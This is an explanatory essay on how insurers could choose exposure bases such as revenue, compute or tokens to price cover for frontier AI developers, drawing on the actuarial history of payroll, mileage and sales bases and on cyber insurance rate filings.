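# Exposure bases for pricing insurance against frontier AI risks

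## How an exposure base turns risk into a premium

An exposure base is the quantity an insurer multiplies by a rate to get a premium. In US workers' compensation insurance, which pays employees who get hurt on the job, the base is payroll, and the employer pays a set amount for every $100 of wages. In car insurance, the base is the number of vehicles and how long the policy covers them.

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It can face claims over anything from a chatbot's bad advice to an attack on a power grid, and an insurer who covers it has to choose a unit to charge by. Insurers usually charge technology companies by revenue. Other candidates are training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), deployed tokens (the units of text or other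 data that models process and generate in use over a period) and the number of models. A business that uses someone else's model, such as a clinic with a chatbot for its patients, has different losses, so an exposure base that suits it may not suit the developer.

### Why a pool needs a unit

Suppose 1,000 identical workshops each face a 1% chance of a $500,000 fire each year. Together they can expect ten fires and $5 million of damage a year. If each owner pays $5,000 a year into a common fund, the fund can cover the expected damage, and each owner trades a small chance of ruin for a modest payment. *Notes on Exposure and Premium Bases* (Dorweiler, 1929) describes insurance as moving losses "from the few upon whom they chance to fall to the many exposed".

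In about one year out of four, the number of fires will fall outside the range of seven to thirteen, so the fund needs a reserve for the bad years. With 100,000 workshops, the expected number is 1,000 and the typical swing is only about 3%. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations* bases the standard method of pricing on this effect, the law of large numbers. When risks are similar and independent, the average loss comes out close to the expected loss, which makes the expected loss a sensible starting point for the price.

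But real workshops differ in size. If one with five employees and one with five hundred both pay $5,000, the small one is subsidising the large one and will leave as soon as a competitor offers a fairer price. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Risk Classification* describes a hypothetical health insurer that charges smokers and non-smokers the same. Non-smokers go elsewhere, the average cost of the remaining members rises, the insurer raises its premium, more non-smokers leave, and eventually the business collapses. Actuaries call this adverse selection. To avoid it, the insurer has to charge each member according to how much risk they bring, which requires a unit for measuring that risk. For example, saying that a policyholder makes 0.2 claims is meaningless without a time period, such as a month or a year.

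### The premium equation

An exposure unit is one unit of the exposure base: $100 of payroll, or one vehicle insured for a year. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, gives the relation on which the rest of pricing depends:

exposure units × frequency per unit × average cost per loss = expected losses

Frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of exposure units. Severity is the average cost of a claim, calculated as total losses divided by the number of claims. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, gives the example of an insurer with 2,000,000 exposure units, 100,000 claims and $300 million in losses. The frequency is 5% and the severity is $3,000. Multiplying them gives a pure premium of $150, which is the expected loss per exposure unit before expenses and profit.

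Expenses come in two kinds. Some are a fixed amount per unit, and others, such as sales commissions, are a percentage of the price. Profit is usually a percentage of the price as well. Since the percentages apply to a price that the insurer has not yet worked out, the formula divides by what remains after taking them off. McClenahan (2001), in *Ratemaking*, writes it as:

rate = (pure premium + fixed expense per unit) ÷ (1 − variable expense share − profit share)

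McClenahan's example has a pure premium of $75, fixed expenses of $12.50, variable expenses of 17.5% and a profit share of 5%. The rate per vehicle is ($75 + $12.50) ÷ (1 − 0.175 − 0.05), or $112.90, so about a third of it goes to expenses and profit. A policy on 15 commercial vehicles at that rate costs $1,693.50.

If the exposure base is payroll, measured in units of $100, an employer with $1 million of payroll has 10,000 units. At a rate of $5 per unit, the premium is $50,000. If payroll grows to $1.2 million, the premium rises to $60,000 without anyone having to renegotiate the rate.

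In practice, different organisations often supply the two parts of the rate. *About Loss Cost Multipliers*, from the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance, gives an example for carpentry. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), an industry body that pools claims data, publishes an expected loss of $5.62 per $100 of payroll. Each insurer then applies its own multiplier for expenses, taxes and profit. On $60,000 of payroll, an insurer with a multiplier of 1.25 charges $4,215 and one with a multiplier of 1.5 charges $5,058. Both use the same base and expected loss per unit, so the premiums differ only because of the insurers' own costs and margins.

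The employer cannot know next year's payroll when it buys the policy, so the insurer calculates the first bill from an estimate. The standard US policy, quoted in Insurance Journal (2015), lets the insurer examine ledgers, tax reports and payroll records during the policy period and for three years afterwards. The insurer uses what it finds to set the final premium. If nobody can audit an exposure base in this way, the insurer has to rely on what the customer reports.

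The first principle in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) defines a rate as an estimate of the expected value of future costs, so past claims matter only as far as they help predict those costs. Insurers have long claim histories for carpenters, whose work changes slowly, but hardly any for AI, so they can count a developer's exposure units exactly and still have little idea what to charge for each. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents, assumes its claim severities because systematic claim histories for such agents do not yet exist.

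### Dorweiler's account of hazard

Multiplying units by a rate makes sense only if losses grow in proportion to the units. Dorweiler's paper is still a good explanation of why they might but often do not.

Dorweiler says exposure exists when "critical conditions" and "injurable objects" are related in a way that may result in accidents. Critical conditions are anything whose presence or absence makes accidents more frequent or more severe, such as a wet floor or a missing guard rail. Dorweiler also counts habits, laws and regulations. Injurable objects are anything that can be harmed, including people.

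He then imagines a very simple world. Identical fixed obstructions stand in a large enclosed area, and identical objects move about freely among them. Any object that strikes an obstruction breaks, and a new one replaces it immediately. In this world,

hazard = critical conditions × injurable objects × time

Twice as many obstructions mean twice as many breakages. The same holds for twice as many objects, or twice as long a period.

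Dorweiler thought that only time keeps this property outside the imaginary enclosure. One real danger may cause many small accidents and another a few terrible ones, so adding a danger does not add a fixed amount of hazard. People and property also vary in how easily and how badly they are harmed. The effect of adding more of them varies too. For example, a second car on an empty road makes a collision between cars possible, while the thousandth car in a jam may slow everyone down and make crashes milder. Time is different because a second month repeats the first if conditions and objects are held constant. Dorweiler asserts this more than he argues for it, but it is hard to dispute.

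The proviso about holding the other two constant fails for a frontier developer, so even time, the one variable that Dorweiler trusted, is a doubtful unit here. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study by contributors from insurers, AI companies and universities, reports that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, or about three times during a one-year policy. Longer tasks do not translate directly into larger losses, but it would be odd to treat the twelfth month of such a policy as a repeat of the first.

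Insurers pay in dollars, so a statute, a jury or a settlement between lawyers has to put a dollar value on each injury. Dorweiler calls this the evaluation standard. Because it varies, the same broken leg can cost different amounts in different places, and losses can rise even when the danger and the number of victims stay the same. Courts are still working out who owes what to whom when AI causes harm, so a single ruling could change a developer's expected losses without any change in its revenue, compute or token counts.

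Dorweiler concluded that even a complete formula for hazard would be too complicated to use. An insurer has to pick one measurable quantity that varies roughly with the hazard and base the premium on it.

### True exposure, exposure base and rating variable

Bouska distinguishes the true exposure, which is the actual potential for loss, from the exposure base, which is only a proxy for it. The true exposure depends on a great many factors and changes from moment to moment. In her example, a car locked in a secure garage has practically no chance of a collision. The chance is somewhat higher on an isolated highway with an alert driver, and much higher on a crowded street with a drunk driver. The insurer charges by the car-month in all three situations. This is reasonable because the differences average out over thousands of cars, and a car-month is meant to measure only the average exposure.

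A rating variable changes the rate per unit of exposure but not the number of units. Bouska's example is a driver's age. Age affects the risk, but a driver of 60 does not cost twice as much to insure as a driver of 30, so age goes into the rate rather than serving as the base. A physician-month can serve as a base because cover for two physician-months costs twice as much as cover for one. The factor with the most uniform relationship to losses becomes the base, and the other usable factors become rating variables.

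Bouska admits that the line between an exposure base and a rating variable is somewhat arbitrary. In home insurance, for example, a $200,000 house costs more to insure than a $100,000 house but not necessarily twice as much, so Werner and Modlin prefer to use the house-year as the base and treat the amount of insurance as a rating variable. Some insurers in the UK and elsewhere instead use the amount of insurance as the base and adjust elsewhere in the calculation for the fact that premiums don't rise in proportion to it. An argument about whether compute, for instance, should be the exposure base may therefore really be about where compute belongs in the formula.

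Insurers leave some factors, such as a driver's mood, out of the formula because they can't measure them, even though an angry driver is probably a worse risk. They include other factors, such as the attitude of a firm's management, as a discretionary adjustment to the rate. If an insurer leaves out a factor it could have measured, a competitor will use that factor to attract the lower-risk customers, which is another example of adverse selection.

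Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws on the economics of accidents to separate a firm's activity level, or how much of a risky activity it does, from its care level, or how carefully it does each unit. For a motorist, these are the miles driven and the caution exercised per mile. An AI developer raises its activity level when its models handle more requests, and its care level when it installs better safeguards against misuse. An exposure base naturally measures activity, while care fits better among the rating variables. Trout notes that care is often harder for an insurer to assess, yet it may explain more of the difference in risk between two developers than activity does.

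Bouska describes how the exposure base matters less as the policyholder grows. The insurer gives more weight to the company's own claims, and for the largest accounts it estimates the company's expected losses and adds expenses, without using exposure units at all. That method requires a loss record long enough to trust, and frontier developers don't have one, despite their size. Where the record is missing, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 53* (2017), which binds US actuaries, directs them to consider data from similar coverages and adjust for the differences. To apply cyber insurance losses to an AI developer, for instance, an insurer has to estimate how much bigger or smaller the developer is than the firms in the data, which again requires a unit of exposure.

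### What makes a good base

For a century, actuaries have repeated much the same criteria for choosing an exposure base. Dorweiler's two were that the base should vary with the hazard and that it should be practical, preferably something the customer already records for other reasons. Later authors split and extended these. Five tests cover the resulting criteria.

1. Proportional to expected loss. With everything else equal, twice the units should mean twice the expected loss. Suppose that doubling the units in fact raises expected losses by only half. A rate that is right for the smaller firm then overcharges the larger one by a third.
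2. Practical. The insurer should be able to obtain the figure cheaply, and everyone should agree on what it means.
3. Verifiable. An outsider should be able to check it. Dorweiler liked payroll partly because companies keep payroll records for their own management and for outside agencies, so that one set of records serves as a check on another.
4. Hard for either side to manipulate. Customers have an obvious reason to understate their units. Bouska adds that underwriters, the insurer's own staff who accept and price risks, do it too: in a competitive market it can be easier to win a customer with a low estimate of the units than to document a discount. An audit should correct the error, but usually about eighteen months later, after the policy has already come up for renewal.
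5. Responsive to change. When the risk grows during the policy, the number of units should grow too. McClenahan prefers payroll to a headcount for workers' compensation on this ground, since the benefits depend on wages and payroll follows wages.

An exposure base can be proportional to risk without being responsive to it. It may rank companies correctly by risk on the day they sign, but then stay the same as each company's risk rises.

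The tests can also conflict. Miles driven reflect the risk of a collision better than car-years do, but insurers stayed with car-years for decades because motorists could misstate their mileage and nobody could check. Devices that record mileage now make miles a workable base in some markets. Insurers also still use payroll, despite a known flaw on the first test. *Payroll May Overstate Expected Losses for High-Wage Workers, NCCI Research Finds* (2026), a report in the trade magazine Risk & Insurance, says that NCCI found that losses do not rise in proportion to wages but still defends payroll as practical and transparent. A good base has to be accurate enough and possible for an auditor to confirm, even if a more accurate one is available.

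Werner and Modlin, like McClenahan, also consider historical precedent when choosing an exposure base, because changing the base can make old data unusable and cause sudden jumps in individual premiums. This is a strong reason to keep the existing base for carpenters, but a weaker one for frontier developers, because insurers have so little data on them.

### What a frontier developer might insure

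A developer faces two kinds of losses, and an exposure base could be proportional to one kind but not the other.

Routine losses are frequent, small and largely independent. For a developer, they are mostly liability claims, in which users or business customers sue over harm they say a model's output caused. Trout and colleagues describe these claims becoming more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. Businesses that use the model also have routine losses, including damage an AI agent does to their own systems and data. Most of this risk currently falls under ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't reflect the risk, though insurers have begun to write exclusions.

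Catastrophic losses are rare losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They could come from misuse, as when someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon, from an accident that brings down critical infrastructure, or from a loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developer can no longer correct or stop. Trout and colleagues think cover for these losses will need government backstops and purpose-built institutions, possibly including a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Trout's 2025 article argues that any compulsory insurance should concentrate on catastrophic risks. Market pressure already gives firms some reason to prevent small harms to their own customers, and ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic harms.

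The premium equation by itself does not distinguish frequent small losses from a rare disaster with the same expected loss. Suppose a developer expects 5,000 independent claims a year at an average of $10,000, for an expected loss of $50 million. Suppose it also has a 1% annual chance of causing a $5 billion disaster, which adds another $50 million in expected losses. The insurer would pay close to $50 million every year for the small claims, but for the disaster risk it would most likely pay nothing for decades and then owe a hundred years of pure premiums at once. Pooling hardly helps when there are so few developers. Ten of them, each paying $50 million a year for the disaster risk, would bring in $500 million a year, a tenth of the cost of one disaster.

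Insurers respond partly with a policy limit, the most they will pay under a policy. If the limit is $500 million, the expected payment for the disaster falls from $50 million to $5 million, and the premium falls with it, but the expected harm to everyone else is unchanged. A premium can therefore be correct for the insurer's own risk and still reflect only a tenth of the risk the developer creates.

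Actuaries also keep catastrophes out of the ordinary averages. If a one-in-twenty-year storm falls within five years of data, the average comes out too high, so they remove the storm and add back a provision for its long-run cost, often taken from a specialist's model. If the data contain no storm, the average comes out too low, and the Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to consider adjusting for missing large losses too. For frontier AI, actuaries have to base the provision for catastrophe almost entirely on models and judgement.

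## How payroll, vehicle counts and sales work as bases, and where they fail

Insurers were already using payroll and vehicle counts to set premiums when Dorweiler wrote in 1929, so they have had about a century to learn the flaws of both. They have also long used sales as the base for insuring manufacturers against claims over their products. For all three bases, actuaries identified a more accurate measure decades ago, but most insurers kept the old one.

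### Payroll

Workers' compensation covers medical bills and part of lost wages. Dorweiler reasoned that within one occupation, the number of injuries depends on how long people work, and the cost of replacing their wages depends on what they earn. Payroll reflects both because it is hours worked multiplied by hourly pay. If a firm doubles its crew's hours, its payroll and expected number of injuries both double. If it doubles their hourly pay instead, it can expect the same number of injuries, but its payroll and the cost of replacing wages for each week off work both double.

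Medical bills track payroll less closely, because setting a broken leg costs much the same whatever the patient earns. Dorweiler answered that doctors' fees and wages both follow the general price level. That helps an insurer compare one year with the next, but not two employers in the same year.

Payroll also saves insurers a lot of repricing because it rises with wages. It rose by 4.8% in 2025, and NCCI (2026) attributes 4.3 points of that to higher wages and 0.5 to extra jobs. An insurer charging per worker would have collected about 0.5% more premium at the same rates, while a typical week of lost wages would have cost it about 4% more.

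Payroll tracks workers' compensation losses less well at high wages because state laws cap the weekly benefit. Once a worker's benefit reaches the cap, higher wages increase payroll but not the benefit. Dorweiler observed that pilots earned so much that nearly every injured pilot received the maximum, so the number of pilots would have tracked losses better than their pay did.

Suppose two building firms each employ 50 carpenters for a total of 100,000 hours a year per firm, and each firm expects five injuries. Each injury costs $6,000 in medical bills plus ten weeks of wage benefits, which the law sets at two-thirds of wages, up to $900 a week. One firm pays its carpenters $900 a week and the other pays $1,800, so over a 50-week year their payrolls are $2.25 million and $4.5 million. The low-wage firm's expected losses are $60,000. The high-wage firm's are $75,000, because the cap limits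 the benefit to $900 a week instead of $1,200. An insurer covering both firms needs $135,000 in premiums before expenses, and the exposure base determines how much of that each firm pays.

| | Low-wage firm | High-wage firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Premium by payroll, at $2 per $100 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Premium by hours, at 67.5 cents an hour | $67,500 | $67,500 |
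| Premium by payroll for lost wages and by hours for medical bills | $55,000 | $80,000 |

A payroll base overcharges the high-wage firm by $15,000, while an hours base overcharges the low-wage firm by $7,500. The mixed base, which a Florida council of unions and employers proposed in the 1980s, has the smallest error, all of it due to the benefit cap.

The example assumes that both firms' carpenters get hurt equally often, but better-paid workers probably get hurt less. Risk & Insurance reports that NCCI sorted claims into wage tiers, each 25 percentage points wide. From one tier to the next, the average payment for lost wages rose by about 21% and the average medical bill by about 10%. Payments for lost wages levelled off above 150% of the state's average wage. Claim frequency fell in most industries as wages rose, and this was the main reason losses shrank relative to premiums. Part of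 the fall is arithmetic, because dividing the same number of injuries by a larger payroll gives a lower frequency. But better-paid workers also tend to have been in their jobs longer, and new recruits are nearly twice as likely to get hurt.

Bouska recounts that in 1984 and 1985, unions and high-wage employers argued that insurers should charge by hours worked, or by a mixture of hours and payroll. NCCI wanted to keep payroll because it was easy to verify and kept the yearly rate changes small. Insurers' records did not include wage levels or union membership, so the state of Oregon carried out a special study. NCCI analysed the data and found no bias among small employers, but among medium-sized ones, losses per dollar of premium were 11% lower for high-wage employers and 12% lower for unionised ones. Bouska found this surprising, because insurers already adjust a medium-sized employer's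 premium for its own claims, which should have narrowed the gap.

Payroll remained the exposure base anyway, though California set separate rates for high-wage and low-wage construction workers, and Florida introduced credits that depended on wages. Werner and Modlin, in their textbook for the Casualty Actuarial Society, report that worries about the transition were one of the main reasons for not switching to hours.

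Hours worked can serve as a base for workers' compensation premiums. Most employers in Washington's state fund pay by hours worked, while all other states use payroll (Washington State Department of Revenue, *Industrial Insurance*, 2022). Washington also uses separate funds to pay for wage replacement and medical treatment (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Unique Premium Rating Features in Washington*). The drawback is that hours do not rise with wages, so the state has to raise its rates to keep up.

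Counting each worker's pay only up to a limit is a compromise between payroll and hours. It moves some of the cost from high-wage to low-wage employers and brings back some of the repricing. Nevada has such a limit, and its rates recently rose 21.6% while rates in general were falling. Gen Re's *Workers Comp Healthy Amid Change* attributes the increase mainly to a rise in injuries and partly to the payroll limit.

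### Vehicle-months and miles

Car insurers have usually charged by the vehicle-month or vehicle-year, regardless of how far the car is driven. Dorweiler thought mileage was a better measure and rejected it only because the devices and records it required were impractical. He also considered charging by fuel, which would have made driving on rough country roads more expensive to insure, even though he thought it was less dangerous. Insurers also know the number of vehicle-years in advance, so they do not have to correct the bill afterwards.

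For a long time insurers also lacked good evidence on how much mileage mattered for an individual car, because most studies compared traffic with accidents across whole highways or states. Ferreira and Minikel (2012) matched Massachusetts insurance records for 2006, car by car, with odometer readings from the state's compulsory annual safety checks. Their data covered 2.87 million car-years, 34 billion miles and $502 million of claims. They counted losses only up to the limits of the cover every driver had to buy, so that people who chose more insurance would not look riskier.

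Claim costs rose with miles driven, but far less than proportionally. When Ferreira and Minikel used mileage alone, a car's expected claim cost grew with miles to the power of 0.36, so a car driven twice as far cost only about 28% more. The exponent rose to 0.40 after they accounted for driver type and territory, and it was 0.46 for ordinary adult drivers in a single territory. Among those whose odometer readings closely matched the policy period, it was 0.54, which means that doubling the miles raised the expected cost by about 45%.

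Measurement error explains some of the shortfall. Cars that showed very low mileage between two odometer checks probably drove somewhat more during the actual policy year, and cars that showed very high mileage probably drove somewhat less, which flattens the curve. Ferreira and Minikel expected insurers with finer categories of driver to find a higher exponent, but their own highest figure is still far below 1.

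This weakens the case for using miles as the base. With an exponent of 0.40, a driver who covers 20,000 miles costs about 1.7 times as much to insure as one who covers 5,000. Pricing by vehicle-year would charge both drivers the same, while pricing only by the mile would charge the first four times as much, which is further from the actual cost ratio. With an exponent of 0.54, the cost ratio is about 2.1, and pricing by the mile is slightly closer. A fixed fee plus a smaller charge per mile fits better than either. Insurers that sell pay-per-mile policies often charge this way, and Verisk's *Looking Towards the Future of Pay Per Mile Underwriting* gives an example in which 5,000 miles at seven cents each add $350 to a base rate.

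Mileage is much more useful when the insurer also knows who is driving and where. Ferreira and Minikel sorted cars into groups by mileage, type of driver and territory, and measured how much of the difference in cost between groups each factor explained. Mileage alone explained 9%, driver type and territory explained 57%, and all three together explained 72%. The choice of base also changes which drivers look dangerous. Senior citizens cost 7% less per car than other adults, but 17% more once the model accounted for how little they drove.

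Telematics devices, which record a car's movements and transmit the data, removed Dorweiler's practical objection. Some insurers of long-haul trucks now charge by the mile. In 2008 MileMeter, a Texas start-up, became the first US company to sell car insurance at a pure price per mile. Progressive, a much larger insurer, verified its customers' mileage but kept the vehicle-year as its unit and gave bigger discounts to people who drove less. Ferreira and Minikel mention other obstacles to per-mile pricing: the cost of monitoring, patents that Progressive held, and regulation. In a survey of 43 state insurance commissioners, 16 states did not allow pay-as-you-drive insurance.

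Charging by the mile also gives people a reason to drive less. Ferreira and Minikel estimated that total mileage in Massachusetts would fall by 5.0% to 9.5% if every driver switched. A vehicle-year base gives no such incentive, because extra miles don't raise the premium. Charging an AI developer by some measure of activity would likewise give it a reason to do less of that activity.

### Sales and the products still in use

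Product liability insurance pays when something the policyholder made or sold injures a person or damages property. The usual exposure base is sales, which companies have to record anyway and auditors can check. Dorweiler thought the quantity of goods was probably the better measure, because a sales base charges more for expensive products, which are often the safer ones. Biondi and Thompson, in *Inflation Sensitive Exposure Bases for General Liability Insurance*, give the example of two chain saw makers. The one that sells a safe, expensive saw pays more premium per saw than the one that sells a cheap saw with few safety features. A manufacturer with its own shops also pays more than one that sells through retailers, because its sales are at retail prices.

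A more serious problem with sales as a base is that products that last can cause losses long after the year they are sold. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 machines a year for ten years and then stops. Each machine lasts twenty years and causes an average of $20 of injuries a year. In year 1 there are 1,000 machines in use and the expected losses are $20,000. In year 10 there are 10,000 machines in use and the expected losses are $200,000. In year 11 the firm sells nothing, so an insurer that charges by sales collects nothing, but all 10,000 machines are still in use and the expected losses remain $200,000.

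Now suppose the insurer sets its rate from the experience of older firms, which have twenty machines in use for every one they sell in a year. The rate is then twenty times $20, or $400 per machine sold. The new firm pays $400,000 in year 1, twenty times its expected losses. Over ten years it pays $4 million, while its expected losses are only $1.1 million. The other $2.9 million of expected losses falls in the following nineteen years, when the firm pays nothing. Total premiums equal total expected losses, but an insurer that takes over the account in year 11 must cover the later losses without receiving any premium.

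Philbrick, in *Implications of Sales as an Exposure Base for Products Liability*, worked out the general relationship:

true exposure this year = this year's sales + (last year's sales × share still in use) + (sales two years ago × share still in use) + …

If sales are steady, the number of products in use equals annual sales multiplied by the product's average lifetime. Annual sales then understate products in use by a constant factor, which the insurer can correct for in the rate. Growth changes that factor. In Philbrick's example of a product with an average life of four years, sales growth of 10% a year reduces the ratio of products in use to annual sales from 4 to 3.41. An insurer can still get the price right if every firm in the industry grows at the same pace. A firm that grows faster than its industry pays too much because it has fewer old products for each new sale, and a firm that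 grows more slowly pays too little.

Philbrick also describes a three-year-old manufacturer of a product that lasts fifteen to twenty years. Its claims looked far better than its industry's, and it wanted to know whether to join an industry-owned insurer. Assuming a fifteen-year product life and steady industry sales, its true exposure per sale was a fifth of an established firm's, so it deserved an 80% discount. The advice was to stay with its existing insurer and ask for a credit.

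Actuaries agree that the number of products in use would be a better base than sales, but companies rarely know how many of their products are still running. Philbrick still favoured sales, with corrections for extreme cases, because measuring true exposure would usually be more trouble than it was worth. Biondi and Thompson concluded that "nothing else is much better" than sales. They considered covering only the products made during the policy year, which would match the losses to the sales, but rejected the idea because it is often impossible to establish when an old product was made and because claims could keep arriving for 40 or 50 years.

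An AI developer that publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) could end up in the machine maker's position, because people can keep running their copies long after the developer stops earning anything from the model.

### Bouska's three kinds of mismatch

Bouska calls the machine maker's problem a temporal mismatch, because the exposure base measures activity in one period and the policy pays for losses that belong to another. Her other example is the claims-made policy, which covers claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. Insurers charge doctors for this cover by the physician-month. But a doctor's first claims-made policy covers few claims, since most patients harmed that year will not claim until later. By the fifth year, claims about earlier treatment are arriving as well, although the number of physician-months a year has not changed.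 Nobody had found a better base, so insurers adjust the rate for how many years the doctor has had this kind of cover. Bouska thought insurers could generally solve temporal mismatches, though only roughly.

An interpretive mismatch occurs when a court reads the policy to cover something that the base did not measure. Suppose an insurer agrees to cover pollution from waste that a factory disposes of after the policy begins, and charges by the ton of new waste. If a court decides that the wording also covers waste from earlier decades, the insurer owes money for thousands of tons it never charged for. The mismatch was worse for asbestos, because courts held that one person's illness could trigger many policies, including some from years after that person had stopped working with asbestos. Even a count of products in use would not have led an insurer to expect those claims. More precise wording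 can prevent the mismatch only if courts enforce it. A similar dispute could arise over AI policies if a developer trains a model in one year, sells it in the next and faces a claim over it in a third.

Bouska's last category, complexity of hazard, is a more basic problem because nobody knows what to measure. Her example is directors' and officers' insurance, which covers company leaders when shareholders, employees or others sue them over their decisions. She lists fifteen factors that might affect the losses, including the number of directors, changes in the share price, hiring and firing policies and how attractive the company is to a buyer. Even the number of directors, the most obvious candidate, fails as a base because doubling it probably does not double the exposure. She suggests that the lack of a meaningful base may explain why insurers at the time were reluctant to sell this cover.

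She separates these problems from ordinary bad forecasting. Insurers historically charged too little for medical malpractice, for example, although there was rarely any dispute about which policy a claim belonged to. An insurer with the right base can fix a low rate by raising it. Insurance for a frontier developer has all three mismatches to some degree, but it most resembles directors' and officers' cover, where raising the rate would not help an insurer tell a dangerous company from a safe one.

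### The 1986 change in general liability

General liability insurance covers a business against claims from the public, such as those from a customer who falls in a shop or someone injured by a product. In 1986 and 1987 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), an industry body that drafts standard policies and rates for US insurers, replaced most of its exposure bases for this coverage.

| Type of business | Old base for premises and operations | Old base for products and finished work | New base for both |
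|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and other sellers | Floor area | Sales | Sales |
| Manufacturers | Payroll | Sales | Sales |
| Contractors | Payroll | Sales | Payroll |

The exceptions included office buildings, which stayed on area, and apartments, which moved from area to the number of units. IRMI, a reference publisher for the insurance trade, still gives sales as the general liability base for manufacturers and sellers.

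One reason was simplicity. To price a small contractor under the old system, an underwriter needed payroll, sales, total contract costs, the building's fire rate and two further rates. Under the new one, the underwriter needed only payroll, which also made the work easier to computerise.

Inflation was another reason. A shop's floor area stays the same when prices double, so an insurer charging by area has to keep asking regulators for higher rates. Biondi and Thompson, who worked at ISO, show that between 1974 and 1980 rates based on area more than tripled, while rates based on payroll rose by about two-thirds. But product liability rates, which were based on sales, almost tripled too. Between 1970 and 1979, general liability losses grew by 413%, sales of durable goods by 151% and payrolls in manufacturing and construction by 119%. Bases that follow prices could not keep up with losses because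 juries were awarding more and courts were making it easier to sue.

ISO also wanted premiums to follow the business cycle. Sales and payroll follow it, but it is less clear that losses do. Biondi and Thompson compared yearly changes in losses with yearly changes in sales and payroll, and found correlations from −0.56 to 0.51, depending on which series they paired. They concluded there was no clear relationship.

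Accuracy was not the main reason for the change from floor area to sales. Biondi and Thompson, writing before the change, had no data to show whether an individual shop's losses followed its sales more closely than its floor area, and Bouska, writing afterwards, still could not say. A busy shop has more customers who might trip, which favours sales. But a shop selling expensive imported shoes may take as much money as a discount store while having far fewer customers.

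Switching from floor area to sales was also disruptive. ISO surveyed about 50,000 policyholders and found that the ratio of sales to floor area varied much more than it had expected, which meant many premiums would jump. It limited the increases and phased them in over five years. Shops that had paid by area now also faced an audit after the policy ended.

Insurers kept payroll as the base for contractors. A contractor's payroll omits its subcontractors' wages, as Biondi and Thompson point out, even though people can sue the contractor over the subcontractors' mistakes. A similar gap would open if a business handed work to AI agents, because its payroll would fall whether or not the public was any safer.

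### Accuracy against ease of audit

Insurers choose exposure bases they can check, then usually try to correct for the inaccuracy by adjusting the rate. California's separate rates for high-wage and low-wage construction workers show how this correction can create a new problem. The state introduced them in 1986, after employers complained and its rating bureau, WCIRB, studied the issue. The bureau chose wage thresholds where losses per $100 of payroll clearly differed between workers above and below, and where few workers earned close to the threshold.

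In 2007 the recommended pure premium for carpentry was $13.00 per $100 of payroll for workers earning below $24 an hour and $4.31 for those earning above it. A carpenter on $23 an hour therefore cost $2.99 an hour to insure, and one on $25 cost $1.08. An employer could save almost $2 an hour by reporting slightly higher wages.

Neuhauser and Donovan (2007), in *"Split" Class Codes*, looked for signs that employers were doing so. They compared the payroll that insurers reported to the bureau between 1996 and 2002 with the wages that workers reported in a large government survey. Between 25% and 30% of low-wage payroll was missing or in the wrong class. In the high-wage class, reported payroll was 14% to 18% higher than it should have been, which suggests that employers had moved some of the missing wages there. The survey may misjudge who counts as an employee, especially in construction,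 so the low-wage figure is less certain than the high-wage one.

Employers misreported payroll on this scale even though it is supposed to be the base that auditors can trust. Payroll reports were most reliable where someone other than the employer had a reason to track the work. Unionised builders pay pension and health contributions to joint trusts for every hour worked, so they report their payroll almost completely. An outside record of this kind may be more useful to an insurer than the right to inspect the customer's own books.

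Most corrections to the rate also need claims data. California could set separate rates above and below each wage threshold only because it had enough claims on both sides. A frontier developer's insurer has no such data, so if it chooses a base only because it is easy to audit, it will struggle to measure or correct the base's errors.

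## Revenue, the usual base for technology and AI policies

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent for insuring AI. When insurers began selling it, they had almost no claims data and needed a measure of size that any applicant could supply. Many chose annual revenue. Insurers in a US state's regulated market must file their prices with the state, so anyone can look up how they set them.

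### From revenue to premium

One such filing is Hartford Steam Boiler's *HSB Total Cyber Rate and Rule Manual* (2015). The insurer starts with a base premium for the customer's revenue band, then multiplies it by factors for the kind of data the customer holds, the policy limit, the deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays) and the customer's security. Suppose a payroll-software company with revenue of $60 million wants cover for the costs of responding to a data breach.

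| Step | Factor | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base premium for revenue of $50–100 million | | $5,225 |
| Holds customers' Social Security numbers | × 1.497 | $7,822 |
| Policy limit of $5 million | × 1.405 | $10,990 |
| Deductible of $25,000 | × 0.95 | $10,440 |
| Top marks for encryption, security testing and backups | × 0.729 | $7,611 |

The last factor comes from a list of fifteen features that the underwriter scores between 0.9 and 1.1. Three scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.729.

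If the company's revenue doubled to $120 million, its premium would rise by only a third, to $10,148. From the top of the lowest band ($10 million) to the top of the highest ($250 million), revenue rises 25-fold and the base premium about 5.5-fold, which is close to the square root of the increase in revenue. The price per $1,000 of revenue falls from 19 cents to 4 cents. By Bouska's definitions, revenue here is closer to a rating variable than to an exposure base, much like the value of a house in home insurance. Other factors can also change the premium more than revenue does. A hospital pays thirteen times as much as a business whose only sensitive records are about its own staff, and the security scores can change the price tenfold.

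The policy limit may explain some of the flattening, because it caps the insurer's payments even as losses grow with the customer's size. But Hartford Steam Boiler used the same curve for data breaches, attacks on computers and lawsuits over lost data. Three separate sets of claims would be unlikely to produce identical curves, so the insurer probably chose the curve by judgement.

### Where the rates came from

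Cyber insurers normally relied on judgement to set prices at the time. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. The filings contained 69 distinct rate schedules. In 19 of them, the insurer charged a flat rate whatever the customer's size. In the other 50, it adjusted a base premium, and in 39 of those the adjustments depended partly on answers to security questions. Romanosky's summary for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions both revenue and the value of a company's assets as starting points.

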